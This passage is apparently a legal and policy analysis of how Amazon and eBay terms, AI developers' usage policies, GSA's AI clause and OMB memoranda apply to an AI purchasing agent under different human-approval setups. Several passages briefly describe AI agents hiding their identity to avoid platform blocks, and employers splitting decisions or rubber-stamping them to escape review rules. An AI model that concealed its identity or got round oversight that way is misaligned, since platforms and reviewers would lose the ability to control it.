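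Browsers such as Comet add another difficulty because one visit can include actions by both the user and the agent. For example, the user might search for a desk, have the agent compare six of them, and then pay. Amazon asks for a label on each request from an agent, and only the browser's developer is well placed to supply it.

Amazon sometimes detects AI agents. In September 2026, it began to block Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, even though Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a message that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use. PPC Land cites earlier research that Amazon was using fingerprinting, which recognises software by its technical traits, to keep out bots. Neither report shows how many agents go undetected.

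### Which agents Amazon blocks

Amazon's shopper definition covers Muse, Comet's assistant and the extension that tries discount codes. A customer cannot tell from the definition which of these Amazon will tolerate, because that depends on what Amazon decides to block. The seller contract leaves the lamp seller with the same uncertainty about the repricing script.

In a statement quoted by Constantin, an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and said that the agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision on whether to take part. Amazon also raised the security concern that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". If credentials were Amazon's only concern, a narrower rule about storing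 passwords would address it.

Amazon's own software complicates its position. Its shopping assistant, Rufus, competes with some of the agents it keeps out. Amazon also runs Amzn-User, which fetches live information from other websites, for example to answer a question asked through Alexa. Many websites use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Amazon tells website owners that Amzn-User "may not follow all robots.txt directives", because a user can initiate its actions. This is close to Perplexity's argument that software acting for a user should be treated as the user. But Amzn-User has a published name that websites can use to block it, whereas Perplexity declined to give Amazon that option.

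A company that wants to run configuration 5 on eBay can ask for permission, which the clause provides for. On Amazon, the company can make the assistant identify itself, but the Conditions of Use don't commit Amazon to giving notice before a block, so the company would be wise to keep a clerk who can order the paper by hand.

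## Usage policies of AI developers

The company that developed an agent's AI model can set rules that apply whichever systems the agent uses, while SAP, Amazon and eBay can set rules only for its use of their own systems. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including businesses that get its AI model, Claude, through a cloud provider and people who use Claude through another firm's product. If the purchasing assistant runs on Claude, the policy applies both to the firm that built it and to the company that uses it.

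### A rule for agents without a definition

The policy doesn't define an agent. Its main rule on agents makes users responsible for ensuring that those they "build or deploy" comply with the policy, including when the agents act "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that a customer can't escape responsibility by arguing that the agent acted on its own initiative.

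This rule doesn't need a definition of "agent" because the policy's prohibitions apply to all uses of Claude. Fraud is prohibited whether a person types the requests or an agent runs unattended, so nobody needs to decide whether the drafting aid in configuration 1 is an agent. The term matters more in a disclosure rule, which requires "consumer-facing chatbots or AI agents" that communicate directly with external users to disclose that they are AI. That rule may not cover an assistant that emails a supplier's sales team, since its members aren't consumers. But a separate rule prohibits using Claude to convince people that they are dealing with a human.

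Anthropic also publishes guidance for agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which gives examples of prohibited conduct but does not define an agent. Two of the examples, making unauthorised payments and using another person's stored credentials without authorisation, could apply to a purchasing agent. A clerk who gives the agent a password for a supplier's website has presumably authorised it to use the password, though the supplier may still object.

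Anthropic's policy prohibits behaviour that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If the assistant hid its identity on Amazon or reached SAP's software through a proxy, its owner could breach Anthropic's policy as well as Amazon's or SAP's. An accidental breach of another company's terms may not count, because circumventing a rule usually means avoiding it deliberately.

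### From a ban to a review requirement

The rules that depend on human review have changed several times. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of the policy since 2023.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from "making automated decisions" about whether individuals should get jobs, housing or credit. It didn't define "automated", so an employer could have argued that the ban didn't apply if a recruiter clicked "approve". Businesses could give consumers legal, medical or financial advice if a qualified professional reviewed it first.

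In June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced a ban on automated decisions with conditions. An employer could use Claude for "resume screening" if a qualified professional reviewed each decision before it became final and the employer disclosed its use of AI. The review requirement covered content for the public and "decisions made about an individual". Anthropic issued another version 20 days later.

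The September 2025 version made employers' position less clear. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Usage policy update* (2025), that the high-risk requirements were for "consumer-facing" outputs and "not for business to business interactions". Suppose a recruitment software firm ranks applicants and sells the ranking to an employer. Both are businesses, and the applicants never see the ranking, so the firm could have argued that nobody had to review it. But the clause itself, quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers". A rejection directly affects the applicant, even if the applicant isn't a customer.

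The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 November 2026 and no longer limits the high-risk rules to consumer-facing uses. It expands the list of high-risk areas from seven to 11 and exempts business operations that "do not advise or decide about a specific individual". The recruitment firm is therefore no longer outside the rules just because its customer is a business.

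Anthropic's 2026 usage policy seems to widen at least one duty for high-risk uses, the duty to disclose the use of AI. Under the 2025 clause, customers had to disclose it if they presented the AI's outputs "directly to individuals or consumers". They must now also tell anyone who is the subject of a decision based on a high-risk recommendation that they used AI. For example, an employer that uses Claude to rank applicants has to tell the ones it rejects, even if they never see anything Claude wrote. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties for high-risk uses stay the same.

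### Recommendations that a person must review

Under the current policy, either a recommendation in a listed area or physical action by hardware triggers the high-risk rules.

The requirements for recommendations apply to legal, medical and financial advice; credit; insurance; housing; employment; education and credentials; access to healthcare; public benefits; and legal status and adjudication. Before a business delivers such a recommendation as advice or uses it to implement a decision, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result.

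Under Anthropic's policy, the subject of the recommendation determines whether the rule applies, and the customer must then provide human review. Under the electronic-agent statutes, by contrast, software counts as an electronic agent partly because it acts without human review.

Buying office supplies isn't on the list, so the high-risk rules don't apply to the ordinary purchasing assistant in any of its five configurations, even if it buys paper on a schedule with nobody watching. It is less clear whether the rules apply if the company asks it to choose between self-employed cleaners. The employment category includes hiring and ranking "candidates", and a cleaner bidding for regular work might be one.

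Several exclusions narrow the rule further. It doesn't apply when Claude carries out "a decision a person has already made", so if a housing manager has decided to offer a flat to a particular tenant, Claude can send the offer without another review. It also doesn't apply when Claude uses a fixed rule, formula or algorithm and "exercises no judgment about the individual".

Where the law permits, Claude can also make some favourable decisions without human review. It can approve and pay an insurance claim in full, approve cover for care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit. The decision must be "wholly favorable" to the individual, so a person must review a recommendation to pay $1,100 of a $1,200 claim, but not a decision to pay the full amount. The exemption does not cover hiring or lending, so a person must review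 even a recommendation to advance an applicant or approve a loan.

For law enforcement and criminal justice, Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using Claude to make or suggest decisions, such as whom to arrest or charge, even if a human reviews the output. Government customers may have different terms, because Anthropic can agree to contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so an agency can't rely on the public policy alone to know what it may do. The 2024 version of the policy already included the clause allowing such contracts, and how far to relax such restrictions was central to Anthropic's later dispute with the US military.

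### Hardware that acts without approval

The second trigger is new in the 2026 version. It applies when hardware acts on Claude's outputs "without human approval" and could do any of six kinds of thing:

- move through shared space
- apply force that could injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body
- control safety systems
- run industrial processes in which a fault could injure someone

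Suppose the company connects the purchasing assistant to a robot that carries boxes of paper along a corridor where staff walk. If the robot acts without human approval, a qualified person must be able to observe and stop it at any time. It must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The robot itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on Claude's output, must enforce limits on the robot's speed and operating area.

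The policy doesn't require anyone to approve the robot's movements in advance, so the company can run the robot on a schedule, as in configuration 5, as long as a qualified person can stop it. The company couldn't let the assistant reject job applicants on the same schedule. One likely reason is that approving every movement would make many robots useless, whereas an applicant can usually wait a day for a decision.

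The trigger is hard to apply to configuration 3, in which a person approves a plan. For example, a supervisor approves 60 deliveries with one click at eight in the morning. The policy refers to "human approval" but does not specify whether a person must approve each movement. It also excludes "waypoints, or commands that a qualified person reviews before they are executed". This exclusion fits well if the 60 routes are fixed and the supervisor has checked them.

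But if a pallet blocks the corridor and Claude plans a new route past the kitchen, nobody will have reviewed that route. The better reading is that the rule applies to it. Since nobody knows in advance which deliveries will need a new route, the company should have its safeguards in place for the whole run.

The exclusion requires a qualified reviewer, but the trigger mentions only human approval. An office clerk who knows nothing about robots could click "approve all", and the company could argue that the high-risk rules didn't apply because a human had approved the movements. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring a qualified person to approve the specific commands the hardware carries out.

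### Screening job applicants

If the company uses the purchasing assistant to screen job applicants, that use is high-risk. For example, 140 people might apply for a warehouse job, and the assistant might rank them, recommend ten for interview and draft rejections for the rest.

In configuration 1, a hiring manager makes the decisions and sends the emails. In configuration 2, the assistant sends each email after the manager has approved the decision. Anthropic's policy treats these configurations alike, even though the assistant sends emails only in the second, because both require a qualified person to review the recommendations before the company acts on them.

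In configuration 3, the manager approves a plan to interview the ten strongest applicants and reject the others. The assistant then decides who the ten strongest are and sends the emails. This use would breach the policy because the manager hadn't decided anything about any particular applicant, though the manager might argue that the assistant was carrying out a decision a person had already made.

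The result changes if the plan is to reject everyone who answered "no" when asked whether they had a forklift licence. Claude then applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgement, much like the spreadsheet in *Mobley v. Workday*. But Claude may need judgement if it has to work out from a CV whether someone is qualified, for example when an applicant mentions five years of driving forklifts but doesn't mention a licence.

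Configuration 4 doesn't meet the policy, because a second model does the review and the policy requires a qualified person. Configuration 5 doesn't meet it either, because the person who reads the log sees the rejections only after they have gone out. The table gives the results for all three versions of the assistant.

| Configuration | Buying office supplies | Screening applicants | Controlling the delivery robot |
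|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drafts only | No high-risk rules | Allowed with meaningful review | No high-risk rules |
| 2: person approves each action | No high-risk rules | Allowed with meaningful review | No high-risk rules |
| 3: person approves plan | No high-risk rules | Prohibited, unless the plan is a fixed rule | Arguable |
| 4: second model approves | No high-risk rules | Prohibited | Allowed with physical safeguards |
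| 5: scheduled | No high-risk rules | Prohibited, unless it applies a fixed rule | Allowed with physical safeguards |

### Review in name only

The policy specifies who must review a recommendation and when, but not what the reviewer must look at or for how long. Suppose a trained recruiter opens the list of 130 proposed rejections and clicks "approve all" after 20 seconds. The recruiter is qualified, has the authority to change the list, and acts before the emails go out, so this breaches the policy only because of the word "meaningfully".

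That word is probably enough in such an extreme case, since nobody can consider 130 applications in 20 seconds. It is harder to apply if the recruiter spends 90 seconds on each one, which would take over three hours. The recruiter's approval rate doesn't show whether the review is careful either. People approve most of what agents propose, but a careful reviewer will also approve most recommendations if they are good. For better evidence, an employer could occasionally insert a wrong recommendation and see whether the recruiter catches it.

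What a person reviews matters as much as how long they spend on it. A recruiter might read the ten recommended applications carefully and never open the other 130. The policy's employment category includes "rejecting" candidates, and in this case nobody has reviewed the recommendations to reject. The employer would need to have someone look at the rejected applications too, or replace Claude's judgement with a fixed rule at that stage.

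Anthropic may find a nominal review hard to detect, because it receives the requests sent to Claude but can't see the recruiter's screen. But tool results normally go back to the model, so an agent's traffic could show 130 rejection emails going out seconds after Claude produced the ranking. Rijo points out that Anthropic can now act if it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version of the policy referred to cases where it had learned of one. Its response could range from a warning to ending the customer's access. An employer that records what its reviewers saw and changed will be better able to answer such a suspicion.

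### A recommendation split into parts

The policy also excludes "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that isn't the "ultimate" high-risk recommendation. The exclusion makes sense for a recruiter who asks Claude to summarise a long CV before reading it, but an employer could also be tempted to divide the decision into steps to qualify for it.

For example, Claude might summarise each application and then score the applicant's relevant experience from one to ten. An ordinary script would then add points for availability and location, sort the totals, and send rejections to everyone with a total below 14. The employer could argue that Claude only produced summaries and analysis, that the script only applied a formula, and that no AI model recommended rejecting anyone.

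This argument is weak for the scoring step. The exclusion for formulas applies only if the model exercises no judgement about the individual, and Claude used judgement when it scored each applicant's experience. Those scores determined most of the ranking, so overall the employer used Claude to screen candidates, which is the listed activity.

A harder case is one in which Claude only summarizes the applications and a recruiter decides without reading the originals. The summaries don't recommend anything, but one that leaves out an applicant's six years of warehouse work could determine the outcome. The exclusion appears to cover this use, so the policy would require neither a review of the summaries nor disclosure to the applicant. Customers or regulators who want those safeguards to apply here could ask whether the person who made the decision had the original information and used it.

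### Rules at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Other developers have written shorter rules on automated decisions. OpenAI's October 2025 Usage Policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, housing and credit, without human review. A separate rule required a licensed professional to be involved in tailored advice that needs a licence, such as legal or medical advice.

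The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy required human supervision for automated decisions in high-risk areas if they had a materially detrimental effect on people's rights. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services required appropriate human oversight of decisions that could have serious consequences for a person, including physical or psychological injury or effects on their legal or financial position, job opportunities or human rights.

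None of these rules depended on whether the software was an agent, but the same agent could comply with one and violate another. Suppose the applicant screener runs on a schedule, and a recruiter checks the log every hour and can reverse a rejection. This could count as supervision under Google's wording, but it would probably fail OpenAI's test because nobody reviewed the rejections before they went out. Under Microsoft's wording, the result would depend on whether an hourly check was "appropriate" for decisions about people's jobs.

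Google's rule covers only harmful decisions, so it also exempts more than Anthropic's exclusion for favourable ones. The screener could arguably advance a strong applicant without supervision under Google's rule, since this doesn't harm that applicant, whereas Anthropic requires a review. However, if there are only ten interview places, advancing one applicant means leaving out another.

In one respect, Anthropic's rule applies more broadly than the other three, because it covers AI that only makes recommendations. Even if a recruiter makes every decision, the recruiter must be qualified and the employer must tell applicants about the AI. An employer whose screener uses models from several developers must follow each developer's policy for the work that developer's model does.

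### Subscriptions for people and access for software

AI developers' terms also distinguish between a person who uses a subscription and software that uses it for them. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to the API and to Claude for Work, its plans for teams and large organisations. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it.

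This is an access test, like Amazon's. If the purchasing assistant's scaffold logs in to a clerk's Pro account and sends requests to Claude, it breaches the consumer terms in all five configurations, unless Anthropic has permitted it. This applies to the drafting aid as much as to the assistant that buys on a schedule, because software operates the account in both cases. The ban doesn't apply to any configuration that uses an API key. A clerk who types a question into Claude's chat window and copies the answer into an order form also complies with the terms.

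The rule is older than most AI agents, and an earlier version of the terms already barred bots and scripts except through the APIs. The rule became more important with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to various AI models to run commands and manage tasks. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*, OpenClaw launched in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic then clarified how its consumer terms apply to such agents, effective 18 February 2026. The clarification centred on authentication, or how an outside program logs in to Claude.

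Price is a likely reason for the restriction. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, while API customers pay for each use. An agent that runs all night would therefore be much cheaper on a subscription, and Anthropic would bear the difference.

Anthropic's current usage policy also applies the restriction to companies that offer such access. It prohibits providing Claude through unauthorised means, including services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions" or misrepresent which product is sending them. A vendor that asked its customers to connect their personal Claude accounts to the purchasing assistant could therefore breach the usage policy, and its customers could breach the consumer terms.

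Anthropic's own agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, are still available through its individual plans despite the ban. In practice, they differ from OpenClaw in whose scaffold they use and whether Anthropic has permitted it. SAP's exemption for endorsed routes works similarly.

Some uses are hard to classify as use by a person or by a bot. Suppose a clerk writes a script that starts Claude Code at 2 a.m. every night to check stock levels. Claude Code is a permitted product, but no person is using it at that hour. Compliance depends on whether Anthropic has explicitly permitted scheduled use on the clerk's plan, which a customer would have to check in the product's documentation.

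The choice of account also affects who pays for mistakes. The consumer terms define "Actions" as steps that the services take on the user's behalf, such as "software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The user is responsible for all Actions and agrees not to rely on any of them without independently confirming its accuracy, which is difficult when the Action is an order that has already reached a supplier. Anthropic limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and the fees the user paid in the previous six months. A clerk who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 under that clause.

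## US civilian procurement: the GSA clause and the OMB memoranda

The US government is a large enough customer to set its own terms for AI instead of accepting a supplier's usage policy. For civilian agencies, most of these terms come from two bodies. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use to buy anything from desks to cloud software, and writes clauses for those contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, issues memoranda on how agencies must use and buy AI.

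GSA's AI clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation. An agency normally changes its purchasing regulations through formal rulemaking, publishing a proposal and considering public comments. A class deviation lets it use different text in a whole class of contracts before it finishes that process. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, told the agency's buyers in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that they may use such text immediately, and that it stays in force until GSA rescinds it or adds it to the regulation. Buyers may also add it to an existing contract if the supplier gets something in return.

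GSA asked for comments on two drafts before it issued the clause. Its account of which software the clause covers changed each time.

### From any AI system to a "material feature"

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. The draft applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" but did not define that term. It took its definition of an "AI system" from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which covers any software or tool that operates wholly or partly using machine learning or other forms of AI, except common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

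The Act takes its definition of "AI" from a 2018 defence statute, which lists five alternatives. A system needs to meet only one of them. One alternative is a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", and another includes "an intelligent software agent". A third is a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task. The purchasing assistant is therefore an AI system in all five configurations, and so is a program that only predicts how much paper an office will use next month. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but according to the law firm Arnold & Porter it didn't change the legal definition.

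Robbins, Cooper and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *AI for GSA Contractors* that the March draft also covered AI that a contractor used while doing its work. A firm hired to repaint a courthouse, for example, could have come under the clause because it ordered the paint with an AI tool.

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, objected to this breadth on behalf of firms that sell to the government. It proposed three tiers of AI use and wanted the clause to cover only the third, core use. Incidental use means commercial tools with embedded AI, supporting use means custom workflows that help with the work but "do not drive deliverables", and core use means AI that directly produces what the contract calls for, or makes decisions. The Coalition cited California, where critics had warned that a broad privacy rule would catch spreadsheets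 and calculators, and the state then narrowed the rule to technologies that "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making.

The California wording is a reliance test. If GSA had adopted it, the clause would probably have covered the purchasing assistant when it bought on a schedule, but not when it was used as a drafting aid. GSA's June draft, announced in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), instead applied when a large language model (LLM) would process government data, with exceptions for LLMs embedded in a "common commercial product" and for LLM functions that were "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase.

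By August the same association had become the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement and had new objections. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), it argued that "processed by" might include software that merely cleans data before the model receives it, and it asked for a bright-line test for "incidental". It also objected to "embedded in" because many products call an LLM through an API and so might not qualify for the exception, although the risk is the same. It correctly noted that "common commercial product" was undefined, but GSA had taken the phrase and its two examples, a word processor and a map navigation system, from the 2022 Act.

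The final clause applies when the government buys an LLM, generative assistant, chatbot, agentic system, LLM-enabled document or productivity tool, or something similar. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the LLM must be "a material feature" and receive or produce government data. The clause stays in the contract but has no effect if the contractor uses the LLM only in its own internal systems, or if the agency neither requires nor opens the product's LLM functions, nor uses them to process its data.

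The Coalition got roughly half of what it wanted. The clause now excludes a contractor's internal use of AI in a supporting role. But the Coalition had also asked GSA to exempt business software with built-in AI assistants, and the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools. Coverage depends less on how much the AI contributes than on whether the government uses it.

### What "agentic system" adds

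According to Wiley's list of the main changes to the clause's definitions, GSA added terms such as "Fully Open Model", "Open-Weight Model" and "Government Usage Context", and removed four terms for companies with different roles in supplying an LLM. The list doesn't include a definition of "agentic system". Under GSA's general rules, undefined words keep "their common dictionary meaning", which is of limited help with a word as new as "agentic".

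A definition of "agentic" would rarely change whether the clause applies, because the clause covers types of product that overlap, and a product that doesn't fit one type usually fits another. Suppose a vendor argued that the purchasing assistant isn't agentic in configuration 2 because a clerk approves every order. The assistant would still be a generative assistant, or at least a "similar" system, and its LLM would still be a material feature. Calling a product agentic also doesn't bring it under the clause if it has no LLM.

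The term matters more for record-keeping. The March draft required contractors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". It also required any AI system that used "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes" to summarise its intermediate steps. This second requirement covered far more than agents, since it would have applied even to a chatbot that looked up one web page before answering.

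*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the final version of the GSA clause requires the vendor of an agentic system to supply a summary of recorded intermediate actions, choices between models, sources retrieved and access by human reviewers. The duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract starts, the vendor may use best efforts to develop it and provide an alternative in the meantime.

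For the purchasing assistant in configuration 5, the summary might show that it checked the stock, compared six suppliers and ordered 400 chairs at 3 a.m. That would help an official find out why the agency bought them. The duty is still weak for a system that keeps poor records, because a vendor whose scaffold never logged the comparison cannot summarise it. Zava sensibly advises buyers to request a summary during a trial and look for what is missing.

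This record-keeping duty is the closest the clause comes to regulating autonomy. The agency can still let the assistant buy without approval, as long as the assistant's actions are traceable.

Both drafts restricted human review of government data, because GSA wanted to keep suppliers' staff from reading agencies' files. In March, GSA proposed "eyes off" procedures that would limit people's access to the data to what was strictly necessary. The June draft called for automated processing "without human content review" during normal operations. The Coalition pointed out, however, that consultants have to read an LLM's output to do their work. The same problem would arise if a vendor's employee approved the purchasing assistant's orders on the agency's behalf. That review would be a safeguard in a private contract but might have breached confidentiality under the drafts.

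### Who owns an agent's actions

GSA has treated actions as a kind of data. In the March draft, "Data Outputs" included "any other output or action produced by the AI System", and the government owned them. If an agent sent an order to a supplier, both the order and the act of sending it would be Data Outputs. Common Paper's addendum doesn't cover the act of sending. The June draft kept the reference to actions.

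The Coalition observed in April that many products choose from a fixed set of possible actions, and it feared that government ownership of the actions would extend to the set itself. It also thought a contractor might have to save every interim response, in which case one restocking run with 300 tool calls would leave at least 300 government-owned records. The final clause excludes technical information generated by the system, and the contractor's own underlying material, from Data Outputs.

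A related rule gave the government any configuration or workflow that a contractor developed specifically for it. For the purchasing assistant, this could include the spending limits, prompts and approval rules written for one agency. In August, the Coalition asked GSA to let contractors keep their reusable "agents, skills, agentic harnesses". The dispute shows that much of an agent's commercial value lies in the scaffold, which the clause mentions only indirectly in a scope based on LLMs.

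### Suppliers' policies and subcontractors

The March draft would have overridden many of the prohibitions in AI developers' usage policies. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". An agency could have argued that these included Anthropic's rule against using its AI to suggest whom to arrest. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA backed away from the broad licence in June. The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed similar language about lawful uses.

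The final clause still prevails over a contractor's conflicting policies and click-through terms, but a usage policy that is merely stricter about human review can apply alongside it.

The June draft set subcontractor duties by role, covering an LLM's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Nvidia objected that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final clause instead flows down to subcontractors that handle government data.

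If the assistant's vendor rents a model through an API, the model's developer receives the agency's requests, so it is likely to be covered. If the vendor instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never sees the data and has no obligation to the agency under the flow-down rule, even though the agent behaves the same way. The Coalition had also warned that large AI companies refuse to negotiate such terms with individual customers. GSA responded by letting the main contractor rely on "best efforts" to check its subcontractors and on their written assurances.

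### The seven-day notice and a new scaffold

Under one of the clause's two main rules on changes, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to a successor model alongside the old one before discontinuing or replacing the old one. Zava reports a minimum of 30 calendar days for major versions and 15 for minor ones. The rule doesn't apply to a new scaffold around the same model, because the model isn't being replaced.

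The other rule requires notice within seven calendar days after the contractor identifies certain material changes. According to Will, these are changes that materially increase bias in the output, reduce "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or lower the output's performance or truthfulness. The categories are defined by a change's effect, not by which component changed, so a change to the scaffold can qualify.

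The clearest example is a vendor update that changes the default approver from a clerk to a second AI model. This removes the clerk's consent as a constraint on what the assistant does. Raising the assistant's spending limit from $500 to $5,000 should also count if the vendor sets the limit, but making catalogue searches faster wouldn't.

A new tool, such as one that lets the drafting aid submit orders, is harder to classify. The vendor could argue that it has removed no guardrail and that the assistant now performs better. The agency could reply that a person had to place every order before the update, which was an effective constraint. The vendor probably has the stronger argument, because the clause refers to reducing constraints, not adding abilities. An agency that wants to know about new tools should add a term about them to its order with the vendor.

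If the agency's own administrator switches off approvals, the contractor hasn't changed anything and owes no notice. Even when the rule applies, the notice may come too late. The seven days run from the date the contractor identifies the change as harmful, so an assistant that places 13 orders a day could place 91 before the agency is told. If the contractor takes a month to identify the harm, the total is much higher.

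The June draft had a more useful rule for this purpose, which required 30 days' advance notice of planned material changes, including changes to the integrator or to the services handling government data. Contractors objected that they often learn about a model change only from the developer's release notes. That is a good objection when another company develops the model, but it is weak for scaffold changes because the assistant's vendor usually writes the scaffold itself.

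Under the final clause, the agency can also run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users, so the tests cover the scaffold as well as the model. Each morning, for example, it could ask the assistant in a test account to buy something over its spending limit, then check whether the assistant stops. According to Will, the government may also suspend its use of the LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems.

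### High-impact AI in M-25-21

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and people's access to employment, housing, credit and government services.

An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using noncompliant systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. These duties fall on the agency and reach vendors through the contract, so GSA's drafts required contractors to provide information for the impact assessment.

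The purchasing assistant isn't high-impact when it buys paper and chairs, even if it runs all night. If an agency uses the same software to rank applicants for rent assistance, the software is probably high-impact, even in configuration 1. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, and the agency must provide human oversight when it is.

An output can be a principal basis for a decision even if the agency or vendor calls it advisory. Suppose the assistant gives each rent-assistance applicant a score from one to 100, and the agency's manual describes the score as "one factor for the caseworker to consider". If caseworkers approve nearly everyone above 70 and reject nearly everyone below, the score is a principal basis for the decision. The caseworker's interview might be another, since "a principal basis" allows for more than one.

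As with the recruiter's approvals, high agreement alone proves little. An agency could get better evidence by giving caseworkers 200 old files without the scores and comparing their decisions with the originals. If many decisions change, the score strongly influenced the original ones. The memorandum's test depends on how the tool is actually used, so an agency may need to repeat the comparison as caseworkers get used to it.

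An agency might use an AI purchasing agent to rank companies competing for a cleaning contract. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. M-25-21 could fill part of that gap, but losing a government contract doesn't clearly fall under any of the interests it lists as protected. A company that suspects that AI rejected its bid may therefore find it harder to invoke the memorandum than a tenant who was refused rent assistance.

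### Buying rules in M-25-22

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, governs how agencies buy AI and has applied to new solicitations since autumn 2025. Agencies must guard against depending on one vendor, keep vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent, and write the safeguards for high-impact AI into contracts. Contracts should also require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. This notice requirement suits the new ordering tool better than GSA's seven-day rule does.

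M-25-22 uses the same statutory definition of an AI system as GSA's March draft, including the exception for common commercial products. The memo doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while performing a contract, but agencies must consider whether to make bidders disclose AI use that the agency didn't ask for.

Neither memorandum has separate rules for agents. OMB's later M-26-04, from December 2025, concerns the truthfulness and neutrality of LLMs rather than how independently they act. An agency that wants human approval for each purchase has to write that into its own contract, perhaps with an authority table like the one for private buyers.

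### The assistant in an agency and inside a contractor

The table applies the clause and M-25-21 to different uses of the purchasing assistant. The approval setting doesn't affect the results, so each row covers all five configurations.

| Use | March draft | June draft | Final clause | High-impact under M-25-21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency buys the assistant to order office supplies | Covered | Covered | Covered | No |
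| Contractor uses it internally to perform a government contract | Covered | Covered if it processes government data, unless incidental | Normally not covered | Normally no |
| Agency gets it as a feature of a common office suite | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the LLM is material and handles government data | No |
| Agency uses it to rank rent-assistance applicants | Covered | Covered | Covered | Yes, if the ranking is a principal basis |
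| Agency buys a version with machine learning but no LLM | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the decision |

The exclusion for internal use leaves out some risky agents. A removals firm hired to relocate an agency's offices might give its AI assistant the agency's floor plans and staff list, and have it buy crates and book vans on a schedule. Because the agency never uses the software, the clause would drop out of the contract, even though an unattended agent is handling government data. Other security rules may protect the floor plans, but the firm would have no duty under the AI clause to keep records of the agent's actions or report changes.

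Will reports that the contracting officer may identify internal tools that the clause should cover, which can close this gap. The officer has to know about a tool first, so there is good reason to ask for the disclosure that M-25-22 suggests.

Internal use can also be hard to distinguish from access by the government. If the assistant emails 60 agency employees to ask how many crates they need and uses their replies to place orders, the employees are arguably using it. The removals firm would argue that answering an email isn't access to software. An agency could avoid the dispute by defining "access" to include conversations with an agent.

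### What counts as a material feature

Whether an LLM feature is material would be better judged by what it can do with the agency's data and money, though the word "material" doesn't clearly require that reading. A vendor might add an AI assistant, behind a button, to purchasing software that has worked without AI for ten years. It could then call the LLM immaterial because the product still works without it, or because it accounts for only 2% of the price. Neither fact is a good measure of risk, since a small feature that can place orders matters more than a large one that rewords product descriptions.

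If the agency signed its contract before the vendor added the button, the clause had no effect at signing. The exemption applies only while the agency neither requires nor uses the LLM functions, so on the most natural reading, the clause takes effect when a clerk first presses the button. The vendor may reply that the agency never "procured" an LLM. It would therefore be safer for the order to state that the clause covers features added later.

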